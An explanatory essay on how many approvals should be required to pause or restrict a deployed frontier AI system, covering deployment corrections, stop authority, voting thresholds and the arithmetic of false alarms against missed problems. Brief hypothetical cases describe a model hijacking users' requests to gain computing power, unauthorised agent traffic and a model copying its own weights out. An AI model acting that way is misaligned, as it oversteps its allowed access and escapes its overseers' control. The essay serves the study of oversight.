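# How many approvals it should take to pause or restrict a deployed AI system

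## Pausing a deployed AI system: the possible actions and who decides

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. Developers test these systems before release, but some dangers appear only afterwards, because users find new ways to misuse a model, outside programmers connect it to tools that extend what it can do, or the tests missed something. Someone has to decide whether to restrict, replace or withdraw the system, usually on evidence that may be wrong. They could needlessly cut off people who depend on the system or leave a dangerous system in use. The number of people who must approve a pause affects how often each of these errors happens, and there is no established number for frontier AI.

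### Why a developer can change some systems after release and not others

A model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Every request, whether it comes from a person or from another company's software through a connection called an API, goes to those computers and passes through any filters the developer has placed around the model. Only the answer comes back. A change made on those computers can therefore reach every user at the next request. Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 for all users on 12 June 2026 after a US government order (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A script that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had left running got a normal answer at 6:57 that evening, Pacific time, and an error message a minute later.

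Some developers publish the weights instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible, because anyone can download the weights, modify them and run them on their own computers. Users can also strip out the safeguards more easily. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in a 2024 report that a site such as Hugging Face can take the file down, but people who already have it can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a network in which users' computers pass files directly to each other.

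The distinction between hosted and published models is not always clear. A developer may have given a hosted model's weights to a partner company, or a thief may have copied them. A cloud company can refuse to run a published model for a large customer, though it cannot stop copies from running elsewhere. Still, a vote to withdraw a system makes sense only if someone can carry out the decision, and the systems for which this is possible are mostly hosted models.

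### The possible actions, from mildest to most severe

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the usual starting point for a list of actions. It sorts a developer's options into five groups: limits on particular users, limits on how often people can call the model, limits on its capabilities or features, limits on the purposes it may serve, and shutdown. A developer could combine several of these. The report also suggests a low threshold for gentle responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown, so the order of severity matters for any voting rule. The main actions are listed below, ranked roughly by how much use each takes away.

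The mildest action is to block certain kinds of request. On Claude Fable 5, automated classifiers check every request for subjects such as offensive hacking and much of biology, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic has kept adjusting the classifiers since the release, including an update to the biology classifier in August 2026, and acknowledges that they also block some legitimate requests.

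A developer can also send the blocked request to a weaker model, so that the user still gets an answer. On the same system, a blocked biology question can go to Claude Opus 5, and a blocked request about attack techniques can go to the older Opus 4.8. This makes little difference to most people but a large one to professional biologists, and Anthropic currently advises against using the system for professional biology work.

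The developer can also limit users by banning particular accounts, capping the number of requests per hour, or cutting off everyone except a list of approved customers. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company learns that agents built on its model are running a destabilization campaign against a small country. It brings back an hourly cap for everyone except customers such as emergency services.

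Rollback replaces the model with an earlier or less capable version for all users, or for all except those on an approved list. It helps only if the replacement lacks the fault, and a developer may not know whether it does in the first hours.

Withdrawal removes the model for all users until further notice. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more once their models are built into hospital or bank software.

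The first three actions are restrictions, which limit what the system may do or who may use it. A pause temporarily stops the whole system, or one class of uses, while someone examines a suspected problem.

O'Brien and colleagues asked developers to prepare for all this before anything goes wrong. Their framework has four stages, borrowed from the way security teams handle computer break-ins: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery with follow-up. Most of the work happens during preparation, when the developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe and sets thresholds for acting. One example is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a new pathogen, which would trigger an emergency meeting and a rollback for all but safety-critical users. The developer also builds the tools, trains staff to use them, and writes its right to cut service into customers'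 contracts. Customers in sensitive fields need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. A written response plan must state who has the authority to act.

Sources disagree on how far developers have done this. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, concludes that no frontier developer's safety framework provides for halting a model already running. That seems slightly too strong, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that mentions rolling back a model and, as a last resort, removing it from the market. But the same review criticizes the framework for not specifying what would trigger the removal or what process it would follow, so the developer has done little more than name the action.

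O'Brien and colleagues called the division of authority "out of scope" and made no recommendation on it. Their open questions include how developers should share the authority to act, and with whom.

### Detecting, judging, approving, carrying out

Part of the difficulty is that "stopping the system" covers four jobs: detecting a problem, judging what it is, approving a shutdown and carrying it out. Another of the invented cases in *Deployment corrections* illustrates all four. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 per cent of a model's answers stop matching the questions. The company detects the problem when customers mark answers as unsatisfactory and some large clients complain. Its security team finds that the stray answers all concern biological data and confirms with several customers that they never asked for any. By five o'clock the team concludes that someone has hacked the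 service. This judgement is partly mistaken, because the model itself is hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. The team leader approves an emergency shutdown, and the engineers carry it out.

Any of the four can fail while the others work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Those agents were not a product in public use, but the gap between seeing a sign and understanding it would be the same for a deployed system. Approval can fail too. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about four fifths of the 1,213 he kept. Among the cases where a stop was possible, those involving deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring mostly had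 someone with the practical means to intervene but nobody with clear authority to do so. Where AI acted physically or autonomously, the technical means were mostly missing. Classification by language models is imprecise, so I would not rely on the exact share, but the two kinds of failure call for different remedies. A voting rule can settle who has authority but cannot provide the technical means to stop a system, which is why *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that rollback and emergency shutdown stay possible at every point of operation.

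Rosenbacke and colleagues put the most emphasis on the difference between checking a system and stopping it. They write that outside evaluators today can look and warn "but not stop". Stop authority is the power to halt a system, so a person who can only recommend a halt does not have it, however influential the recommendation is.

### The basic terms

The examples below are invented, and so are their figures.

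| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A person, team or organisation that examines a system and reports whether it is dangerous | A university laboratory tests a chatbot for help with making pathogens |
| Approver | A person or body whose agreement a decision formally requires | The head of security must sign before engineers withdraw the chatbot |
| False alarm | A warning or pause when there is no problem serious enough to justify it | The laboratory reports a dangerous recipe that proves to be harmless |
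| Miss | A serious problem that produces no warning or no pause | The laboratory clears the chatbot, which then helps someone attack a power grid |
| Hit rate | The share of serious problems that an evaluator or rule catches | The laboratory catches eight serious problems out of ten: 80 per cent |
| Base rate | The share of reviewed cases in which a serious problem is really present | Four reviews in 200 concern a serious problem: 2 per cent |
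| k-of-n rule | A rule under which action follows when at least k of n named parties vote for it | A pause follows when three of five laboratories vote for one |

An evaluator may or may not also be an approver. If five laboratories send reports to a chief executive who alone decides, there are five evaluators and one approver. The laboratories' agreement affects the decision only as much as the executive allows.

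### Votes to stop and votes to continue

A quorum is the number of members who must take part for a vote to be valid, which is separate from the number of votes needed to pass something. If a seven-member safety board has a quorum of five and decides by a majority of those present, three votes are enough to pause a system when five members attend. If the rule instead required four votes out of the full seven, three would not be enough, however many attended. A quorum also lets absent members block a pause, a power they may not deserve. If three of the seven stay away, the remaining four cannot pause anything, even if all four believe the system is dangerous.

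The rule must also specify what the members are voting on. Suppose five approvers vote on whether a system may remain in use, and it needs four approvals. One refusal still leaves four approvals, but two leave only three, so two refusals end its use. In general, if k of n parties must approve continued use, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop the system, because n − k refusals still leave k approvals.

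| Approvals needed to continue, out of five | Refusals that stop the system |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 |

A rule on how many approvals are needed to continue therefore also sets how many refusals will stop the system. Unanimity is a demanding standard for continued use, but it lets any one party stop the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where the controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. At the other end of the table, where one approval is enough to continue, the system stops only if all five parties refuse.

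"A majority must agree" is ambiguous for the same reason. On a board of six, where a majority is four, a three-three split leaves the system running if four votes are needed to stop it, but stops it if four votes are needed to keep it running.

### When approvers do not answer

The conversion assumes that everybody votes. In an emergency, some approvers will be asleep, travelling or unwilling to commit themselves. If no option gets the required votes, the default outcome applies.

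Suppose two of five approvers want to stop a system, one wants to continue, and two do not reply. If stopping requires three votes, the system keeps running. If continuing requires three votes, the system stops. The two rules would always give the same result if all five voted, but they differ here because a missing vote counts as a vote to continue under the first rule and as a vote to stop under the second.

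A deployed AI system keeps running by default until someone intervenes, so an approver who does nothing in effect lets it continue, unless the rule provides otherwise. An unreleased model, by contrast, stays unreleased while its approvers decide. The rocket example is therefore of limited use for deployed systems. If a company requires unanimous approval for a launch, each approver can veto the launch, but that requirement gives them no veto over keeping the system running afterward unless the approval expires and needs renewal.

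Developers can set a different default. In the night-time case above, an automatic limit cut off most customers before anyone had voted, because more than 3 per cent of answers had drawn complaints. The chief executive and the head of security were both asleep, and the response plan let the team leader order the shutdown without them. O'Brien and colleagues ask that every plan set out such a chain of command for when senior people cannot be reached. Developers can also use a provisional pause, which keeps the system off until a set time and then ends unless further approvers confirm it.

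A system can also stay stopped by default after a pause. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that a model that has caused losses while its abilities exceeded its safeguards should not resume operation until someone has validated the safeguards against the abilities it has shown. This protects against a hasty restart, but it can also keep a system stopped after a false alarm until the reviewers respond.

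### Four positions

Some people would let a single objector stop a deployed system, because missing a danger could do far more harm than pausing needlessly. Others would require several evaluators to agree, since any one of them may be mistaken and people learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. A third option is to give the decision to one executive, who takes advice from the evaluators and is personally accountable for the outcome. Still others want a government to order the stop, arguing that a company with revenue and customers to lose is poorly placed to judge its own product.

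## How the number of votes required trades false alarms against missed problems

The disagreement over whether one objector or several should be needed to stop a system is partly about values and partly about arithmetic. Four quantities determine the best number of votes: how often evaluators catch a real problem, how often they raise a false alarm, how common serious problems are, and how much more harm a missed problem does than a needless pause.

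In this example, five evaluators each examine a deployed system separately and vote on whether to pause it. Each has a hit rate, h, of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate, f, of 10 per cent, which means a vote to pause in one out of ten reviews where nothing serious is wrong. The base rate, b, is 1 per cent. These numbers were picked for convenience, not measured from real evaluators, so they and the results that follow from them are only illustrations.

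### The chance of getting k votes

Suppose there is a real problem. The chance that three particular evaluators vote to pause and the other two do not is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 2 per cent. There are ten ways to pick three evaluators out of five, so the chance of exactly three votes is about 20 per cent. The same method gives 41 per cent for exactly four votes and 33 per cent for all five. These add up to 94 per cent, so a rule that requires three votes misses about 6 per cent of real problems.

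The general formula comes from the binomial distribution:

P(at least k of n vote to pause) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n

Here p is the chance that one evaluator votes to pause, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j evaluators out of n. With p = h, the formula gives the panel's hit rate, and one minus that is its miss rate. With p = f, it gives the panel's false-alarm rate. Multiplying the chances together is correct only if the evaluators' errors are independent, meaning that one evaluator's mistake does not change the chance of another's.

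| Votes required, out of five (illustration) | Real problems missed | False alarms when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.001% |
| One evaluator alone, no panel | 20% | 10% |

Each extra vote required lowers false alarms and raises misses, but the amounts vary widely. Going from one vote to two removes four fifths of the false alarms and adds less than one percentage point of misses. Going from four to five adds 41 percentage points of misses and removes almost no false alarms, because hardly any remain. Panels that require two or three votes make fewer errors of both kinds than a single evaluator. With one vote required, the panel raises more false alarms than a single evaluator, and with four or five it misses more problems.

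The idea that a group can outperform its members goes back to a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Condorcet gave each voter a single accuracy figure, which is a serious limitation when problems are rare. If only 1 per cent of reviews involve a problem, an evaluator who never votes to pause is right in 99 reviews out of 100, but a panel of such evaluators would miss every problem. Later versions of the theorem avoid this by requiring voters to be right more than half the time both when there is a problem and when there is none. The five evaluators in the example meet both requirements.

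The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz treated the two kinds of error separately from the start. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compared two ways an organisation might decide on investment projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes up through the levels and needs approval at each. In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve it. Sah and Stiglitz later added committees that require k approvals from n members. A project has the same odds of approval in a hierarchy as in a committee that must be unanimous (k = n), and the same odds in a polyarchy as in a committee that needs only one approval (k = 1). Other committees fall between the two.

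This matters for pauses because many companies have a hierarchy without having chosen a voting rule. If a warning about a deployed model has to convince a team leader, a department head and three more levels of management before anyone acts, the company is in effect requiring five votes, and it will miss two thirds of real problems, as the five-vote row of the table shows. Hierarchies are popular because they save work. When nothing is wrong, most warnings stop at the first reviewer, so a hierarchy performs about 1.1 reviews per case, compared with five for a committee and about 4.1 for a polyarchy, where the search goes on until somebody votes to pause.

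### How often a pause would turn out to be justified

When serious problems are rare, most pauses can be false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is only 8 per cent. Suppose there are 100,000 reviews and 1 per cent of them concern a system with a serious problem. A two-vote rule pauses the system in 993 of those 1,000 reviews, but also in about 8,065 of the other 99,000. Only about 11 per cent of the pauses (993 of some 9,058) are therefore for a real problem.

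Bayes' rule puts this into a formula. If H is the panel's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, both from the table above, then

P(real problem, given a pause) = b × H / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

| Votes required (illustration) | Pauses per 1,000 reviews | Share of pauses that are justified | Chance of a real problem when exactly this many vote to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 415 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 91 | 11% | 0.7% |
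| 3 | 18 | 53% | 20% |
| 4 | 8 | 94% | 90% |
| 5 | 3 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The last two columns differ because a rule that requires three votes also applies when four or five evaluators vote to pause. The 53 per cent is therefore an average over strong and marginal cases. When exactly three of the five evaluators vote to pause, the chance of a real problem is only one in five.

If exactly two of the five evaluators vote to pause, the chance of a problem falls from 1 per cent before the vote to 0.7 per cent. The two votes are evidence of a problem, but the three votes against are slightly stronger evidence that there is none. Someone who hears only that two independent laboratories want a system stopped would draw the wrong conclusion, because the number that examined it and found no problem matters just as much.

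These results depend heavily on the base rate of serious problems, which depends on when people call a vote. If a company convenes the panel only after customers have complained or a monitor has tripped, serious problems might be present in one case out of ten. The share of pauses that are justified then rises to 21 per cent with one vote required, 58 per cent with two and 92 per cent with three. The evaluators are just as accurate as before, and the share rises only because the cases they review are more suspicious.

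### Finding the best k

A rule can be worth having even if few of the pauses it triggers are justified. If a pause causes a few hours of inconvenience and a missed problem causes deaths, nine needless pauses for each useful one may be acceptable. Judging this requires the ratio R, the harm of one missed problem divided by the harm of one false alarm.

A needless pause does one unit of harm, a missed problem does R units, and q is the probability of a real problem given the votes. Pausing does harm only if there is no problem, so its expected harm is 1 − q, while the expected harm of leaving the system running is q × R. Pausing is at least as good when q × R ≥ 1 − q, or equivalently when the odds of a problem, q / (1 − q), are at least 1 / R.

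Bayes' rule says where those odds come from. They are the odds before the vote, b / (1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, L. That ratio is the chance of seeing these votes if there is a problem, divided by the chance of seeing them if there is none. Putting the two statements together and rearranging gives the rule:

Pause when L ≥ (1 − b) / (b × R)

With identical evaluators, j votes to pause out of n give L = (h / f)ʲ × ((1 − h) / (1 − f))ⁿ⁻ʲ. In the example, each vote to pause multiplies L by 8, because evaluators are eight times as likely to cast one when a problem is real as when it isn't. Each vote to continue multiplies L by 2/9, so changing one vote from "continue" to "pause" multiplies L by 36. Since L always rises with the number of votes to pause, the best k is the smallest number of votes at which pausing is worthwhile.

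| Evaluators voting to pause, out of five (illustration) | Likelihood ratio L | Pausing is worthwhile if a miss is at least this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 183,000 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 5,070 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 141 |
| 3 | 25 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 910 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 0.003 |

If a missed problem does 10 times as much harm as a needless pause, the best rule requires three votes. At a ratio of 1,000 it requires two, and at 10,000 it requires one. At a ratio of 10, the expected harm over 1,000 reviews is equivalent to 14 needless pauses under the three-vote rule, 81 under the two-vote rule and 27 under the four-vote rule. At a ratio of 1,000, the equivalent figures are 148 under the two-vote rule, 409 under the one-vote rule and 588 under the three-vote rule.

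Three votes is the best rule in the table whenever a miss is between about 4 and 141 times as bad as a false alarm, so two people who disagree thirtyfold about the harm of a miss can still agree on the rule. With these evaluators, letting a single objector pause the system makes sense only if a miss is at least some 5,000 times as bad as a needless pause. Someone who believes a missed problem could kill thousands of people will not find that number absurd, but someone thinking about a chatbot that gives bad tax advice probably will. The entry for zero votes means that if a miss is more than about 183,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should stop even when all five evaluators say it is fine, because five clean reports cannot lower the risk enough.

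Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived this rule for investment committees. Their formula is the same as the one above, with accepting a good project in place of pausing for a real problem. They combined the right-hand side of the inequality into a single number that describes how bad the average project is, and proved that k should rise as that number rises. Here, that means k should rise as serious problems become rarer or less harmful. They also showed that a simple majority is exactly right when evaluators are equally prone to both kinds of error and the costs and the base rate balance out. That condition is narrow, and there is no reason to expect decisions about pausing AI systems to meet it.

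Some evidence suggests that choosing k this way works better in practice than defaulting to a majority. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as checking facts and finding faults in computer code. They estimated the models' error rates on half of the items and compared voting rules on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing k by the formula, as if errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and allowing for shared errors reduced it to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from taking costs into account. However, these conditions were very different from those of rare and very harmful problems, because nearly half the items in the mathematics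 and code tasks were faulty, and the two kinds of mistake never differed by more than a factor of four once weighted by cost and frequency.

R and b have to be estimated separately from the formula. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose an "off switch" for AI, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development and deployment around the world. They note that false alarms could do harm, and they list the right balance of false positives to false negatives as an open question. Elsewhere they write that if the switch is pressed too late, "humanity loses". Taken literally, that implies a missed problem is so much worse than a false alarm that the formula would set the threshold for stopping at one vote or none, at every review,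 however good the evaluators were. Their suggestion that the switch should have several levels of severity is more promising, because a false alarm does less harm when the action is milder, and each level can have its own best k.

### Why noisier evaluators sometimes call for fewer votes

To test whether less reliable evaluators should need more votes to act, we can replace the five evaluators with worse ones, each with a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent. If three votes are required, the new panel misses 32 per cent of real problems and raises false alarms in 16 per cent of harmless cases. The best k changes as follows.

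| Cost ratio (illustration) | Best k, accurate evaluators (h = 80%, f = 10%) | Best k, noisy evaluators (h = 60%, f = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 (pause without a vote) |

At a ratio of 10 the intuition is correct, and the rule goes from three votes to unanimity. At 1,000 it is backwards.

The effect of noisy votes depends on which choice would be better with no evaluators at all. With a base rate of 1 per cent, the break-even cost ratio is 99. Below that ratio, the better choice without evidence is to leave the system running, so pausing it requires enough votes to justify a change. Noisy votes are weaker evidence (changing one from "continue" to "pause" multiplies L by 3.5, against 36 for an accurate evaluator), so more of them are needed. Above 99, the better choice without evidence is to pause, so keeping the system running requires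 enough votes to continue. If the votes are noisy, that number rises, and fewer votes are needed to pause.

Noise therefore pushes the best rule towards whatever one would have done without the panel, which makes the panel less useful. If missing a real problem is 10 times as bad as pausing needlessly, never pausing does as much harm as 100 needless pauses per 1,000 reviews. Under its best rule, unanimity, the noisy panel does as much harm as 95 needless pauses, because it misses 92 per cent of real problems. The figure for the accurate panel is 14. No choice of k comes close to closing that gap, so a company with a noisy panel would do better to improve its evaluators than to argue about the threshold.

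The best k also depends on which kind of error the evaluators make. If they still catch 80 per cent of problems but raise false alarms 30 per cent of the time, the best k at a cost ratio of 10 rises from three to four, because each alarm is weaker evidence of a problem. If they keep the 10 per cent false-alarm rate but catch only half of the problems, the best k at a ratio of 100 falls from three to two, because the absence of an alarm is weak reassurance. Sah and Stiglitz found that the effect of evaluators' quality on the best k is "ambiguous in general". But they showed that when the two error rates are equal, the best rule moves towards a simple majority as evaluators improve, whether it started above or below that threshold.

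### Adding more evaluators

A rule such as "three objections stop the system" has a different effect on a panel of five than on a panel of twenty. If k stays the same while the panel grows, misses become very rare and false alarms become more common. The table again uses the accurate evaluators and a cost ratio of 10.

| Evaluators (illustration) | Fixed k = 3: misses | Fixed k = 3: false alarms | Best k | Best k: misses | Best k: false alarms |
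|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.86% | 3 | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 10 | 0.008% | 7.0% | 5 | 0.6% | 0.16% |
| 20 | almost none | 32% | 10 | 0.06% | 0.0007% |

If each evaluator independently has a 10 per cent chance of voting to pause a system when nothing is wrong, thirty evaluators will cast an average of three false votes. Adding evaluators has an even stronger effect when one vote is enough to pause the system, as the chance of a false alarm rises from 41 per cent with five evaluators to 88 per cent with twenty. A company that gives every new outside partner the power to stop a system therefore makes a pause easier to trigger each time it adds one, whether or not it intends to.

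When k grows along with the panel, both kinds of error fall. Sah and Stiglitz proved that k should increase with n, but by less than the number of evaluators added. If the two error rates are equal, k should rise by one for every two evaluators added. The evaluators in the example miss problems more often than they raise false alarms, so k rises slightly more slowly, by about 0.42 per added evaluator. These results don't account for the cost of evaluators. Sah and Stiglitz remark that if evaluation were free, an organisation could eliminate error by making the panel large enough.

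There is also a limit on how k may grow as evaluators are added. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) studied how groups of animals should decide whether, for example, a predator is near. It used a general result that both errors shrink as members join only if the required share of votes is above the individual false-alarm rate and below the individual hit rate. In the example, any share between 10 and 80 per cent will do, including a majority. A majority would be too high a bar if the evaluators were very cautious about reporting problems, with a hit rate of 40 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Five of them would miss 68 per cent of problems under majority rule, and fifteen would miss 79 per cent. If one fifth of the votes were enough, going from five evaluators to fifteen would cut misses from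 8 to 3 per cent and false alarms from 23 to 4 per cent.

Marshall and colleagues also recommend that groups act on less than a majority when danger is rare or false alarms are especially harmful. Sah and Stiglitz would require more votes in those conditions because they hold each evaluator's error rates constant. In the model used by Marshall and colleagues, individuals already take these conditions into account and react only to strong signs of danger, so even two votes are strong evidence. For the cautious evaluators above, the best k on a panel of five at a cost ratio of 10 is two, whereas the original evaluators needed three. A company that tells its evaluators to object only when they are very sure, and also requires a majority, is adjusting twice for the same risk of false alarms.

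In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) pooled radiologists' judgements and found that larger groups caught more true cases and raised fewer false alarms. The improvement levelled off at around nine readers. That number is specific to those radiologists and should not be a target for AI panels, but the result suggests that the first few additional evaluators bring most of the benefit.

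### When some evaluators are more reliable than others

A k-of-n rule counts every vote equally, which makes sense only if the evaluators are equally good. Z. Chair and Pramod Varshney worked out the general case in 1986, for a control centre that must decide from several sensors' yes-or-no reports whether a target is present. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) restate the result in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*. The best decision is still to compare the likelihood ratio with a threshold, and taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote. A vote to pause from evaluator i adds ln(hᵢ / fᵢ) to the total. A vote to continue adds ln((1 − hᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)), which is negative. The system pauses if the total reaches ln((1 − b) / (b × R)). When all the sensors are identical, the weights are equal and this becomes a k-of-n rule.

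Suppose the panel has four of the noisy evaluators (h = 60 per cent, f = 30 per cent) and one excellent laboratory, with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. With a base rate of 1 per cent and a cost ratio of 10, a pause requires a likelihood ratio of at least 9.9. If the laboratory and one other evaluator vote to pause, the ratio is 45 × 2 × (4/7)³, or about 17, and the system should stop. If the four others all vote to pause and the laboratory does not, the ratio is 2⁴ × 0.102, or about 1.6, and the system should keep running. The laboratory's vote carries nearly five times the weight of each other vote. No value of k can reproduce the best decision in both cases, because the rule would have to pause the system on two votes but not on four.

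The weights are hard to know. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* points out that Chair and Varshney's rule needs every detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, which are often unknown. The paper estimates these rates by counting how often each detector agrees with the combined decision of the others. This is reasonable for sensors that make thousands of readings, but it looks less promising for AI evaluators because serious problems are rare. At a base rate of 1 per cent, an evaluator who has reviewed 200 cases has seen about two real problems, too few to distinguish a hit rate of 60 per cent from one of 90. An evaluator who agrees with the others may also just share their blind spots.

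Equal votes are therefore a reasonable default when nobody has good evidence about which panel members have better judgment, but they are hard to justify when one member has run extensive tests and another has only read the summary.

### What the calculations assume

The most important assumption is that evaluators err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this can fail even when voters never talk to each other and vote in secret, because shared evidence or methods will make them wrong in the same cases. Five evaluators who all rely on one flawed test could have a much higher miss rate than the tables show.

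The calculations also assume that each evaluator votes according to what they found. Evaluators might instead vote based on what they expect others to do, or on who pays them. Sah and Stiglitz showed that evaluators with a common goal gain nothing by voting the opposite of what they found if their hit rate is at least a half and their false-alarm rate is at most a half. They excluded evaluators who always vote the same way regardless of the findings, because a group that coordinates its voting would do better to shrink the panel and adjust the voting rule.

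A vote also conveys little of what an evaluator found. An objection based on a faint suspicion counts as much as one based on a working demonstration of an attack. Viswanathan and Varshney note that a centre that receives only the sensors' decisions performs somewhat worse than one that receives all their data. The same should hold for a board that counts objections without reading the reports. The formula also treats all serious problems as equally bad and assumes that a pause prevents all the harm, when some may already have happened.

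Finally, the figures describe a single decision, but developers review deployed systems repeatedly, and each review could produce a false alarm. If the five original evaluators voted every month on a system with no problems, and their errors in one month were independent of those in other months, a two-vote rule would have a 64 per cent chance of causing at least one needless pause within a year. A three-vote rule would reduce that chance to about 10 per cent.

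## The case for letting one person or evaluator stop the system

In the example with five evaluators, letting a single objector pause the system made sense only if a missed problem did at least some 5,000 times as much harm as a needless pause. That figure assumes that all five looked for the same danger and four found nothing, but often the other four have not looked for it. Suppose one laboratory tests a chatbot for help with making pathogens and votes to pause, while the other four test only how easily it can be hacked. Their votes to continue carry no information about pathogens, so the only evidence is the one vote to pause, which multiplies the odds of a problem by eight. With the same base rate of 1 per cent, pausing is then worthwhile once a missed problem is about 12 times as harmful as a needless pause (99 divided by 8). These numbers are again illustrative, but they show how much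 the case for a single objector depends on what each evaluator tested.

### Why the person who sees the danger may be alone

Inside a company, the people who work directly with a model are likely to notice trouble first, and they are rarely senior. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that an organisation's incentives tend to favour whoever has the less cautious view of the risk. She points to aviation, where real accidents and failures in simulator experiments often trace back to a junior crew member's warning that did not reach a senior one. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977, a junior officer doubted the captain's decision but did not insist. Airlines now train junior crew to be assertive, but this reform gave the co-pilot a right to an answer from the captain, not a right to stop the aircraft.

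Supporters also argue that a developer can undo a pause within the hour by switching the model back on, whereas some harms are irreversible, such as the spread of a pathogen recipe.

Their third argument is that requiring agreement lets the least concerned people decide. This is true if all five evaluators must vote to pause, because the system then keeps running until the least worried one agrees. If three of the five votes are enough, the third most worried evaluator decides, so the argument is weaker. Either way, the person who has seen the danger must spend time persuading others while the system stays in use.

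Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people or institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. Those people or institutions must also answer for failing to do so. Under this definition, a committee that reaches the right answer after the harm has happened does not have control. However, a single executive with good information and the right powers would meet the definition, so it supports fast and clear authority more than it supports a veto for every evaluator.

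### The launch roll call and the factory cord

Rosenbacke and colleagues say the advantage of letting a single "no-go" stop a rocket launch is that "nobody has to win the argument". This matters when the evidence is a half-understood reading on a screen. For the same rule to work with a deployed model, approvals would have to expire. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest such a scheme for AI agents (programs that keep acting on a standing instruction). Each agent would have a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. If a company did the same for a whole model and required every evaluator to agree to each renewal, any one evaluator could stop the model at its next expiry date, as in a launch roll call.

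Their other main example is the andon cord on Toyota's assembly lines. They say any worker can pull the cord and stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it. *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), from Lean Blog, a website about manufacturing methods, quotes the company's own description of the real procedure, which is milder. Pulling the cord lights a lamp and a supervisor hurries over, while the line keeps moving to a fixed position. It stops there only if the worker and supervisor have not solved the problem.

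The actual assembly-line procedure is arguably the better model for AI. One worker can start a countdown without anyone's agreement, and the line stops if no supervisor comes before it ends. An AI company could likewise let any evaluator start a countdown that ends in a pause unless someone resolves the concern. The weakness is that the system keeps running during the countdown. That delay is acceptable when the problem is a badly fitted car door, but not when a model is copying its own weights to an outside computer.

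Protecting workers from punishment seems to matter as much as giving them a cord to stop the assembly line. In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) attributes the difference to fear and mistrust at Ford. Comparing two plants cannot prove that, but the gap is far too large to be explained by Ford having fewer faults. Existing law offers limited protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1980 American ruling, *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall*, under which workers may refuse a task that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. The ruling lets an engineer stop her own work but not halt the project.

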